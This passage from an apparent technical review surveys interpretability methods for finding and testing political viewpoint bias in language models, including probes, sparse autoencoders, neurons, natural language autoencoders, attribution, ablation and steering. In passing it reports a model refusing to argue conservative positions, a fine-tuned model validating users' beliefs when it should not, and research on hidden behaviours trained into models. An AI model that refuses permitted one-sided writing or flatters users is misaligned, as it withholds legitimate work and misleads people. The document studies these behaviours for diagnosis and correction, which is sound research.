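The score is the AUC, the chance that a random Republican tweet gets a higher value than a random Democratic one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the earliest layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and changed little after that. Tam chose layer 18 for steering because the signal is stable there and enough layers remain for a change to affect the output. At that layer the AUC was 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets kept out of training, and the two parties' average values were 1.94 standard deviations apart.

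When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. That accuracy can't be compared directly with an AUC, but a gap of 1.94 standard deviations corresponds to an accuracy of about 83% if both parties' values follow bell curves of the same width. The activations therefore contain considerably more information about party than the model's answers do.

Subtracting the average Democratic activation from the average Republican one gave a much worse direction than the probe, with an AUC of 0.715 compared with 0.945. Tam takes this as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. It may, but the difference in AUC alone doesn't show this, since the probe is also a single direction. Suppose the parties differ by 1 on each of two entries in the residual stream, while tweets within a party vary by 0.5 on the first entry and by 5 on the second. The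 average difference weights both entries equally, which gives a gap of 2 and a spread of about 5, so the parties overlap heavily. A probe learns to rely on the first entry, where the gap is twice the spread.

Tam then steered the model on 150 unfinished sentences, changing the activations by 15% to 30% of their length. Some completions flipped as expected. Given "Medicare for All would", the model called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right and a "more equitable and effective" way to provide healthcare when pushed left. Completions about which car to buy or how to power a home hardly changed.

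Other completions took positions associated with the opposite party. Packing the Supreme Court is associated with Democrats, yet the leftward push produced a warning, attributed to Barack Obama, that it was a "grave threat" to democracy. The rightward push produced text that called it a power grab by Trump and then argued that a court of 13 justices would be constitutional. On repealing Obamacare, both pushes produced text opposing repeal, and the rightward one cited medical associations. Tam counts the Obamacare case as a change of style. It seems at least as likely that the direction captures how partisans talk, and whom they quote, more reliably than which policy they support.

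Removing the direction didn't reliably produce neutral text either. Without it, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". The steered model also invented quotations, attributing words to real politicians and commentators that Tam could not trace. Tam gives examples but no success rate, so it is unclear how often the reversals occur.

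### What else a probe may have learned

The two parties differ in more than their opinions. Democrats may tweet more about voting rights and Republicans more about the border, so a probe could separate the parties by topic. They also use different words for the same thing, such as "estate tax" and "death tax". Individual politicians have habits too. Tam notes that Rand Paul, a Republican senator, tweets "Happy Festivus" every December. A probe trained on one year's greeting, labelled "Republican", can label the next year's correctly even though the greeting isn't partisan.

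These confounds can make the developer's attempt to correct the bias fail. If a direction mostly represents the topic of voting rights, pushing against it will change the subject of an answer without changing its slant. If it represents party vocabulary, the answer may contain the same argument in different words.

The most common check is to shuffle the labels, so that each text has a random party or score, and retrain the probe. Kim and colleagues did this and got a correlation of about 0.15, compared with 0.85 for the real labels. It was probably above zero because, with so many heads, some fit random labels slightly by luck. This shows that the probes can't fit just any set of labels. It doesn't rule out topic, vocabulary or habit as explanations for the higher correlation, because shuffling also breaks their link to the labels.

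Testing on held-out topics is a better check for most purposes. For example, the developer trains the probe on every topic except immigration, then tests it on immigration. A probe that has learned only which topics each party talks about will fail this test. The developer can also hold out people, by excluding all of a politician's tweets from training and testing the probe on them.

Testing on text from other sources is the most demanding check, because speeches, manifestos and news articles share few writing conventions with tweets. Kim and colleagues' test on news outlets is a partial version of this check, because it changes the kind of source but still identifies each source by name. Tam reports no tests with shuffled labels or held-out topics, so an unknown part of the 0.935 may come from topic and authorship.

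A developer could avoid several of these problems by taking labels from the bias audit. The two requests in a pair have the same topic and form, so a probe trained to tell the better-treated request from the worse-treated one would track the bias much more closely. Finding enough examples would be difficult, though. Claude Mythos 5.1 fails about two dozen pairs in Anthropic's test, far too few to train a probe with thousands of weights.

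### Finer concepts than left and right

"Left" and "right" each combine several positions. Someone can want higher taxes on the rich and tighter immigration rules, and a single left–right direction has no place for that combination. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, split the scale into four dimensions, each with a left and a right end:

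- Economic: equality or market
- Diplomatic: globe or nation
- Civil: liberty or authority
- Social: progress or tradition

The dataset contains about 10,000 statements on 17 topics, including taxes, immigration, guns and religion. Every left-leaning statement has a right-leaning counterpart on the same topic, so a probe can't tell left from right just by recognising the topic. This makes the statements better data for probes than tweets or lawmakers' names.

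The researchers compared three methods for finding directions in eight open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Probes did best, correctly classifying 92% to 96% of statements on average, depending on the model. Subtracting average activations reached 64% to 92%, and taking the direction along which activations vary most reached 50% (no better than guessing) to 84%. These figures use the best layer for each dimension, so they somewhat overstate the accuracy of all three methods.

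In Llama 3 8B, Hu and colleagues found that a left-leaning direction from one political dimension and a right-leaning direction from another had a correlation of 0.85 at layer 8. Steering the model left on one of these dimensions would therefore have pushed it right on the other. At layer 28 the correlation was −0.17, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model gradually separates the concepts.

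The overlap in the early layers may be less meaningful than it looks, because it comes from the third and least accurate method, and at that depth the model has barely begun to separate left from right on any dimension. It is still a good reason to check whether a direction overlaps with others before steering with it.

Hu and colleagues also tested the probes on questions from two public political quizzes. The fine-grained probes stayed accurate, while a probe trained on a single left–right scale got worse. This is a proper test on text from another source, but quiz questions are short, explicit statements of opinion, much like the training data. One-sided summaries and lukewarm essays rarely contain such statements.

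In one steering experiment, the researchers asked Mistral 7B about raising taxes on the rich and looked at which word each layer would have produced next. When they steered the model to the political right, the leading candidate in the late layers was "negative", but in the last two layers it changed to "subject", which can begin an answer saying that the question is subjective and that the model can't take a position. A model can therefore have an internal lean that doesn't appear in its answer, and a probe at a middle layer would detect it.

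### Carrying a direction over to other tasks

A direction found with politicians' names is useful for correcting bias only if it also affects the tasks people use the model for. Zhang's University of Chicago master's thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2026), tested this on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Zhang trained probes on attention heads as Kim and colleagues did, then steered the models during three other tasks.

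In the first task, the models labelled 240 political statements as leaning liberal or conservative. GPT-4o-mini had written the statements in the voices of 40 lawmakers. When Zhang steered Llama 2 to the left, it labelled more of the statements conservative, and when Zhang steered it to the right, it labelled more of them liberal. With 32 heads steered, the correlation between steering strength and the average label was −0.97 for Llama 2 and −0.99 for Qwen. Zhang attributes this to the model labelling other texts relative to its own position, so that steering the model also shifts the centre point it uses.

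Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite. Steering it left made it call more statements liberal, with correlations of up to 0.94, although the correlation changed sign when Zhang steered exactly 32 heads. Zhang suggests that later training merged the model's own leaning with its perception of bias. A simpler possibility is that steering left made the word "liberal" more likely regardless of the statement's content. Each correlation is based on only seven steering strengths. Values near −0.97 show a consistent trend, but the effect could still be small, and weaker values such as 0.43 could easily be chance.

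In the second task, a simulated vote, Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or as a conservative and asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. As liberals, all three chose Biden at every steering strength. As conservatives, Llama 3.1 and Qwen moved slightly towards Trump when steered to the right, but Llama 2 became more likely to choose Biden. The instruction to be a liberal or a conservative may have already fixed the answer, leaving steering little to change. In a 2025 conference paper of the same title, Zhang suggests another explanation, that models store political ideology in several partly separate structures.

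In the third task, the models had to rewrite the statements neutrally. A strong push to the left added a reference to "systemic oppression" to a statement about privacy and student safety. An equally strong push to the right produced text that soon became incoherent.

Zhang also applied text-trained probes to images in Qwen3-VL, which processes both images and text. The average probe score for a politician's Twitter images correlated with their voting record at 0.58. The correlation for official portraits was 0.54, though the model may simply recognise the faces. Zhang acknowledges that the probe direction probably mixes ideology with recognising politicians, and proposes training probes on party manifestos instead.

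A direction found on one task may therefore not work on another, or may shift the model's output the opposite way. It is safest for a developer to look for the direction on the same kind of request that showed the bias, and to check its sign there before using it.

### Political features in sparse autoencoders

Tam combined the two kinds of search by training SAEs on the tweet activations and using party labels only to rank the resulting features. At layer 18, a probe on the SAE features alone reached an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for a probe on the full activations, so the SAE lost a little of the partisan signal.

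Of the ten features with the most weight in that probe, five had a clear political theme. One was active on voting rights and threats to democracy, and the thirty tweets that activated it most were all by Democrats. Another was active on attacks on the administration over tax collection, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and its top thirty were all by Republicans. A third was active on angry rhetoric from both parties, with 16 of its top thirty tweets from one party and 14 from the other. Labeling these features by party is risky because their themes look like the talking points of particular years. A feature for attacks on the administration could easily become active on the other party's tweets when the presidency changes parties.

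In *When Models Refuse*, Kabir (2025) used SAEs to compare the assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Both models responded to 126 political statements under various instructions. When told to answer as a conservative, Gemma usually did so, while Llama often refused, especially on divisive social issues. Steering also had a larger effect on Gemma. It could lower Gemma's probability of a liberal answer from nearly 100% to 45%, but Llama's only from 96% to 80%.

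Kabir then ran the statements through two public SAEs, each with about 131,000 features. On an average statement, Gemma had 7.3 times as many active features as Llama. Across all the statements, Gemma had 18,458 active features and Llama had 4,412. Kabir concludes that Llama refuses because it lacks the political concepts needed to argue the conservative side, not simply because of a safety rule. To test this, Kabir switched off 71 political features in Gemma, which then refused far more often on most topics.

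If a model refuses to argue one side because of a rule it learned, retraining could remove the rule, but if it can't represent that side's arguments, the developer would have to teach it those arguments first. However, the evidence that refusals come from an inability to represent the arguments is weak.

The counts include every feature that was active on the statements, including features unrelated to politics. The number of active features also depends heavily on how the SAE was trained. Tam's first SAEs averaged more than 27,000 active features per activation, while a different design on the same model allowed only 64. Kabir points out that the two public SAEs are the same size and were trained on similar text, but they may not be equally sparse. The Llama SAE was also trained on the base model, not the assistant version that Kabir tested.

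Kabir's main results on Gemma lack an important comparison, the removal of 71 unrelated features. Removing that many features might disrupt a model enough to make it refuse, whatever the features represent. Tam's results also count against the idea that Llama lacks the concepts, because the same Llama model wrote fluent conservative arguments against Medicare for All and a higher minimum wage when steered to the right. Training that makes the model cautious about conservative personas seems a likelier explanation for at least some of the refusals.

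Kabir also had GPT-4o-mini guess the topic of each statement from the descriptions of its active features. It could not assign a topic in 69% of cases for Llama and 39% for Gemma. The descriptions, which Kabir took from the public website Neuronpedia, may partly explain these results. For one feature of Llama 3.1 8B, Neuronpedia lists three automatic descriptions: answering questions, stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and language about political bias and comparisons between parties. A developer who searched for "political bias" would find this feature, but it might instead represent disclaimers, which assistants often give when asked to compare parties.

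### Individual neurons

Training an SAE takes a lot of computing, and the result depends partly on chance. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reproduce what a part of the model computes. It finds that some transcoder features copy single neurons, while the rest change when training starts from a different random seed. This raises the question of whether a developer could use the neurons directly.

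Each transformer layer contains an MLP block made up of many neurons. An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so each neuron is a built-in steering vector. Researchers mostly gave up on interpreting individual neurons because one neuron is often active on several unrelated kinds of text.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that neurons are easier to understand by looking at what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on a question about password-cracking software and on another about the Bible. Both times it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

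In a companion post, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, test whether neurons are useful in practice. The procedure needs no labels and no extra training:

1. Collect the passages that activate each neuron most, an automatic description of them, and a readout of the concepts the neuron adds to the output.
2. Have a Claude agent or a simple similarity search pick the neurons that match the concept of interest.
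3. Use the activity of those neurons to detect the concept, or add their output vectors to steer the model.

Neurons chosen this way generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models.

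Other groups have reached similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely.

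Neurons are a promising but unproven way to find viewpoint bias. Harmful text is easier to find than political slant because it tends to contain harmful words and ideas that a neuron could represent. An answer may be slanted because of what it leaves out, such as the strongest counterargument, and searching neuron descriptions is unlikely to reveal an omission. This search would work better for biases that appear as recognisable text, such as disclaimers given for only one side.

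A newer method produces descriptions directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, so unlike most research on political features, it has been used on a large commercial model. The descriptions can include traits that the model has inferred about the user, such as gender or occupation. If the model infers political views in the same way, the descriptions could help with biases that depend on who is asking. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful description, so the developer has to check each description by other means.

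### What each method needs

The table compares the methods by what they need beyond access to the model's activations.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss or mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on names of politicians or outlets | A few hundred names with ideology scores | May detect reputation or party membership instead of political content |
| Probe trained on partisan text | Thousands of texts labelled by party | May detect topic, vocabulary or the habits of individual authors |
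| Difference between average activations | Two contrasting sets of text, ideally matched by topic | Often separates the sides less well than a probe, because it includes noisy dimensions |
| Separate probes for economic, diplomatic, civil and social views | Opposing statements on the same topics for each dimension | May not carry over from explicit opinions to subtle slant |
| Probe trained on uneven pairs from a bias audit | Many pairs in which one side got the worse answer | Has too few examples if the model rarely fails |
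| SAE features | A trained SAE and descriptions of its features | Misses signals the SAE doesn't reconstruct; descriptions may be wrong, and feature counts depend on the SAE's design |
| Individual neurons | Descriptions of when neurons are active and what they add | May miss slant that consists of omissions or is spread thinly over many neurons |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two further copies of the model, trained to describe and reconstruct activations | Descriptions may be plausible but false |

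## Testing whether a feature causes the biased answers

A feature can be active every time a model gives a biased answer without helping to produce the bias. Suppose a model writes weaker essays against gun control than for it, and one of its features is active only when it argues against. The feature may just represent the topic of gun rights. An earlier feature, such as one that represents a conservative user, may activate it and separately weaken the essay. Or it may represent hedging the model has already written.

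A feature may affect the output less than its activity suggests. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 Small, an early model with 124 million parameters, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". An SAE found features that were strongly active when a particular name was the answer. Ablating one of them reduced the model's preference for that name by 0.7, compared with a normal lead of 3.7 for the right name. With fifteen ablated at once, the model was still right 98% of the time. The features most selective for one name tended to have the weakest effects, with a correlation of −0.56. This is one simple task in an old model, but it's a good reason not to choose features by how closely their activity matches the bias.

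Developers have three tests for whether a feature matters. In order of cost, they are attribution, ablation and steering.

### Attribution

Attribution estimates how much each feature contributed to an output without changing any features. After the model processes a prompt, one backward pass (the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights) calculates how sensitive the output is to every activation. Multiplying the output's sensitivity to a feature by the difference in that feature's activation between two cases gives the feature's estimated contribution.

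Here is an invented example. A model tends to open essays against gun control with a disclaimer. Its score for starting with one is 1.0 higher on a request for an essay against gun control than on the matching request for an essay in favour. One feature has an activation of 3.0 on the request against and 1.0 on the request in favour. The score rises by 0.2 for each unit of the feature, so the feature's estimated share of the gap is

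(3.0 − 1.0) × 0.2 = 0.4

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) applied the same idea to a whole SAE dictionary in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, using a method OpenAI calls latent attribution. They sampled several answers to each prompt from a misbehaving model and paired each bad answer with an acceptable one to the same prompt. They then looked for the features that made the bad answer more likely relative to the acceptable one.

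They define a feature's effect through mean ablation, which replaces the feature's projection with its average over a wide range of prompts. The effect is the resulting change in the model's loss on an answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, so it rises when the answer becomes less likely. Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every feature, and their SAEs typically have two million. They therefore assume that the loss changes in a straight line as the projection changes:

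ΔL ≈ −(g·d)((h − h̄)·d)

Here h is the activation on one token of the prompt, h̄ is the average activation, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient, which gives the sensitivity of the loss to each entry of h. Then g·d is the slope of the loss along the feature, and (h − h̄)·d is how far the feature's activation is from its average. The estimate is large only if the feature both affects the answer and is unusually active. The researchers average it over the tokens of the prompt, subtract the value for the acceptable answer from the value for the bad one, and average the result over all pairs. The estimate is a first-order approximation, so it ignores any curvature in the loss.

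Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, and a transformer's activations on a prompt don't depend on the text that comes after it. Feature activations on the prompt are therefore identical for both answers, and only the gradients differ. Pairing the answers also cancels out much of what they have in common, such as their topic.

OpenAI's earlier method, which found the misaligned-persona feature, compared a model's activations before and after a harmful round of training. Dupre la Tour and Mossing prefer attribution for two reasons. The features that change most during training need not cause the behaviour, so a shortlist of them can leave out the cause. The comparison also requires a closely related model without the problem, which the developer of a biased model may not have.

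They tried both methods on two models. They had 35 pairs of answers from a model that had become broadly harmful after training on inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from one that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. For each model, they took the 100 features with the largest attribution difference and the 100 with the largest activation difference. They then turned each feature down in the misbehaving model or up in a well-behaved one, and had a model grade the new answers. For both models, the attribution list contained more features that changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

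The same feature ranked first on the attribution list in both case studies. Amplifying it increased harmful answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either list. The passages that activate it most are long political arguments, but amplifying it makes the model's answers aggressive and inflammatory, so the researchers named it "provocative". A developer who labelled it from the passages alone would have thought it was about politics and might have missed its effect on tone.

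Neither case study is about viewpoint bias, but the method should work on a model whose answers to the same request vary. If a request for a conservative essay sometimes gets a full answer and sometimes an evasive one, the developer can pair the two answers and compare their activations. If the model is evasive every time, the developer has to compare opposing requests instead, as in the invented example, and the activations will differ because of topic and vocabulary as well as slant.

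### Ablation

The developer can check the estimates by ablation, which means changing one feature at a time and rerunning the model. In the invented example, the developer takes the request for an essay against gun control and lowers the feature from 3.0 to 1.0, its value on another prompt. Researchers call this kind of replacement activation patching. The gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.7, so the feature accounts for 0.3 of the gap instead of the estimated 0.4.

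One likely reason is that the sensitivity isn't constant. Attribution used its value at 3.0, which was 0.2. If the sensitivity falls steadily to 0.1 as the feature drops to 1.0, its average is 0.15, and 2.0 × 0.15 = 0.3. In that case, averaging the sensitivity at several points between 3.0 and 1.0, as integrated gradients does, would have given the right answer with a few more passes through the model. Alternatively, another feature may become active once this one has dropped far enough, and partly replace it. The sensitivity at 3.0 wouldn't show this.

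Attribution can also underestimate a feature's effect. Some features are so strongly active that a small change to them makes no difference, so their attribution is close to zero even though removing them entirely might remove the bias. A developer who ablates only the features with the highest attribution will miss them.

The result also depends on the replacement value. Setting the feature to zero instead of 1.0 would raise the estimated effect from 0.4 to 0.6, and zero may be a value that the feature never has on such requests. An average is usually safer. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies the direction that separates one language from another, removes only the part of the projection that differs from the average activation μ:

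h → h − ((h − μ)·d)d

If ablating the feature closes part of the gap, and the controls below rule out general damage, the model was relying on the feature for those answers. If ablation closes none of the gap, the feature may still be involved. For example, when two features are active and either is enough to produce the disclaimer, the disclaimer disappears only if the developer ablates both. Ablating promising features in groups, as well as one at a time, can reveal such cases.

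The most common control is a random direction. *Steering the Language Axis* scales random directions to change the activations by the same amount as the real intervention. In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, a random direction typically has an overlap of only about 0.016 with any given feature, so it's very unlikely to match the tested feature by chance. But the tested feature can easily have a larger effect than this control, because the model may not use most random directions. Random features from the same SAE are a stricter control, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing show the typical range of these features' effects alongside the results. An even stricter control uses features that are equally active on the same political requests but have no apparent connection to the slant.

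The developer should also run the ablation on unrelated prompts. If ablating a "gun rights" feature makes recipes worse, the ablation is damaging the model in general. Political topics that the model already handles evenly are another control. The developer also has to measure both sides of each pair, since an ablation that adds disclaimers to essays in favour of gun control would close the gap without improving anything.

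### "Us versus them" bias

In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) used attribution and patching to study "us versus them" bias, the tendency to write more positively about an ingroup than an outgroup. Their 660 prompts cover 165 identities, from liberals and MAGA supporters to nurses and cricket fans. A typical prompt is "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", and its counterpart replaces "We" with "They". The bias score compares the probabilities of happy and unhappy words among the most likely next words. "Us versus them" bias is closer to social bias than to viewpoint bias, but a developer could use the same methods for either. The four models studied are all old: GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

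The researchers looked for important edges rather than features. An edge is a connection through which one attention head or MLP block feeds into a later one, and Llama 3 8B has about 542,000 of them. The researchers ran each prompt in its original form and in a corrupted form, which in the main experiments replaced the identity with the meaningless "abc". An edge's score is the difference between the activations it carries in the two runs, multiplied by how sensitive the bias score is to that activation. This is the same first-order approximation that OpenAI used, except that the activation from the corrupted prompt replaces the average activation.

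The paper concludes that the bias is concentrated in a small share of the edges. In GPT-2 Small and Llama 3, removing the top 5% of edges cut the attribution score by at least 90%. But when the researchers patched those edges with corrupted activations and measured the bias itself, it fell by only 5.7% in GPT-2 Small and 35.5% in Llama 3. The gap between the attribution and ablation results is far larger here than in the invented example, and most of the bias remains unexplained. The top edges do matter somewhat more than random ones, though. Patching the top 1% reduced the bias by 3.2% to 35.6%, depending on the model, while patching the same number of random edges reduced it by 1.6% to 9.9%.

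Prama and colleagues call the edges unstable because the 300 with the highest scores changed after further training. After training on the works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to the prompts, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its top edges for positivity towards the ingroup, and Llama 2 kept 2%. After training meant to reduce the bias, Llama 3 kept none of its top edges for ingroup positivity but 84% of those for the combined bias. Developers should therefore repeat the causal tests after every round of training. However, comparing only the top 300 edges may exaggerate the instability, because if thousands of edges have similar scores, a slight change could replace much of the list while the model works much as before.

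The researchers call the edges entangled because patching them also damaged the models' general language ability. In Llama 3, patching the top 1% of edges cut the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by 54%. But patching random edges cut it by 50% and increased perplexity, a measure of error in predicting ordinary text, three times as much. Corrupting more than 5,000 edges at once seems to break the model whichever ones are chosen. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the bias is any more entangled with general ability than the rest of the network.

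### Steering in both directions

Steering takes more work than the other tests, because the model has to write complete answers at several strengths and a grader has to compare them. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B with five SAE features and the probe direction at strengths of −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6. Covering 12 political, scientific and non-political prompts took 360 answers. Testing a dictionary of two million features this way would take 120 million answers, so developers use attribution and ablation to shortlist features first.

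If a feature causes the bias, changing it more should change the slant more, up to some limit, and raising and lowering it should have opposite effects. In the invented example, raising the feature from 1.0 to 3.0 on the request for an essay in favour of gun control should make disclaimers more likely, and lowering it on the opposing request should make them less likely. If both changes make the essays worse, the developer is probably just disrupting the model. If both produce the same position, the direction doesn't control that position. This happened when Tam steered the model left and right and got text against repealing Obamacare each time.

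Successful steering shows that the feature can produce the slant, but not that it normally does. A feature whose activation never exceeds 4 in ordinary use might make answers strongly partisan at 30, but that would reveal little about the model's everyday answers. Steering is therefore most informative at strengths within the normal range. Ablation shows whether the model relied on the feature in particular answers, but not what the feature would do elsewhere. A feature that passes both tests is a much better target for correction than one that passes only one.

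Steering experiments need the same controls as ablation, especially steering random features at equal strength and testing unrelated prompts. In Anthropic's experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, steering a feature for one topic sometimes changed answers on another.

### Readable descriptions of activations

Natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a description and back again, can suggest features or ideas to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two copies of the model. The verbalizer writes the description, and the reconstructor recreates the activation from the description alone. The verbalizer receives the activation where the numbers for a word would normally go. Without preparation it writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both copies on Claude's guesses about what a model would be attending to in various texts. During the main training, a penalty keeps the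 verbalizer close to this readable style.

Variance explained measures how well an autoencoder reproduces a model's activations, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reproduction. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score doesn't mean the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that to score well, a description only has to contain enough information to identify the activation. As a hypothetical example, if the verbalizer wrote "a text about sailing" for every conservative request, the reconstructor could learn that "sailing" stands for conservatism, and the score would be just as high.

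The August 2026 experiment *how robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that something like this can happen. The researchers trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way, except that they had Claude make the initial guesses false. The autoencoder still explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. This may be partly because the false guesses usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the passage about the last word contributes most to reconstruction. The model is small and the training set was limited. But even for the normal autoencoder, only 7.6% of claims were plausible, down from 21% before the main training.

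Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 is more accurate. In its descriptions, 64% of claims about a text's general theme are right, compared with only 24% of claims about specific details. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for repeated themes.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in descriptions of a model's activations by adding a short final phase of training in which a judge model rewards true claims and penalises false ones. Applying the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. They also found that the descriptions contain information that is hard to get by asking the model directly. Qwen3-8B identified an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations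 than from the essay itself. If the same holds for a user's politics, the descriptions could help explain why a model treats some users differently.

Descriptions are much less useful for showing what caused an answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. They tested whether a description could reveal that the mark had caused a wrong answer. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped much.

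*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ability on behaviour from ordinary conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict which edits to a prompt would change a behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misreported the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Neither descriptions from a natural language autoencoder nor SAE features improved Claude's predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

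The experiment also points to a simpler test for viewpoint bias. If a description suggests that the model is reacting to a user's conservatism, the developer can remove the signs of conservatism from the prompt and sample the answer 30 more times. This tests whether those signs affect the answer, but it doesn't identify the internal feature that produces the effect.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues test descriptions more directly by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyme, the description suggested it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the new line ended with "mouse" or "house". In another experiment, they edited a description so that it had even numbers being penalised instead of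 rewarded. Steering with this edit made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did.

A developer could do the same with "conservative user" and "liberal user". But Šekrst and Geld object that the edited activation may work like a new instruction in the prompt. A changed answer would then show that the model can respond to the idea of a liberal user, but not that this idea shaped the original answer. To find out, the developer would still have to ablate whatever represents the user's politics and see whether the gap between the two sides closes.

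## Tracing the bias to a stage of training

Ablation and steering can show that a feature makes a model's answers one-sided. The right remedy depends on how the model came to use that feature, which these methods don't show.

A slant that comes from the system prompt is the easiest to fix. If the slant disappears when the developer removes the prompt, only the prompt needs rewriting. A slant from a narrow fine-tune, such as a few thousand examples that a business added to give the model a house style, is also fairly easy to undo, because the developer can rebalance the examples and repeat a short training run. If the slant comes from the human or model preferences used in post-training, the developer has to change what those preferences reward, or the next round of training will probably bring the slant back. Pretraining text is the hardest source to change. Developers would usually leave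 the base model alone and train the assistant to behave differently, because few would train a model from scratch to correct its politics.

Several sources can also combine to produce a bias. Pretraining might teach a model better arguments for one side than for the other, and post-training might then reward the model for using them.

A developer with saved copies of the model from each stage of training can run the same audit on all of them to see where the slant first appears. Base models don't reliably follow requests for essays, so researchers usually give them unfinished sentences to complete.

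### Llama before and after post-training

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Meta's post-training repeated three steps over several rounds: training on example answers, rejection sampling (keeping the best of several sampled answers) and direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Meta used no reinforcement learning.

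Both versions continued the 84 sentence openings mentioned earlier, on subjects including abortion, the Vietnam War, evolution and cooking a steak. Tam then projected each version's layer 18 activations onto the partisan direction found with congressional tweets, where a positive score means Republican.

The base model took sides, but not always the same side. It called abortion access "a right, not a privilege" and wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". It described the conservative Heritage Foundation in the foundation's own voice and wrote about the ACLU, a civil liberties group, as "we". The post-trained model took no sides, and its scores varied much less:

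| Measure over 84 prompts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Different SAE features active | 706 | 244 |

The range overstates the change somewhat, because the Heritage Foundation prompt alone is almost five standard deviations above the base model's average. The standard deviation is a fairer measure, and it fell by a factor of about 3.4.

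Tam also tracked five SAE features with recognisable political content, including attacks on Joe Biden, progressive legislation, and crime and inflation. These features were occasionally active in the base model. The anti-Biden feature activated on the Heritage Foundation prompt, and a feature for social justice advocacy activated on six prompts, some of them about breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. In the post-trained model, none of the five activated on any of the 84 prompts.

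This SAE keeps only the 64 strongest features for each text and sets all the others to exactly zero, so a feature that post-training pushed from 60th place to 70th would show up as zero. Tam stresses that the features were at zero and not merely weaker, but features that had only weakened could produce the same zeros.

Tam steered the base and post-trained models along single features on 12 of the prompts. At the highest strength, the anti-Biden feature made the base model call federal diversity programs "a joke", while the progressive advocacy feature made it call them "a moral imperative". The post-trained model described the programs in neutral terms both times. Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but stops it from affecting the text.

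### A right-leaning score for neutral text

The post-trained model's text was neutral, but its average score of 0.169 looks right-leaning, at more than twice the average for tweets by Republican members of Congress (0.080). Tam therefore used the SAE to find out where the score came from.

If ω is the partisan direction, b is the SAE's constant offset and ε is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, the score splits into three parts:

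h·ω = b·ω + Σ zᵢ(dᵢ·ω) + ε·ω

On average, the offset contributed 0.114, the features 0.041 and the unexplained part 0.013 (these add up to 0.168 rather than 0.169 because of rounding). The offset is the same for every prompt. Tam attributes it to the congressional tweets used to train the SAE, since the offset is roughly the centre of the training data.

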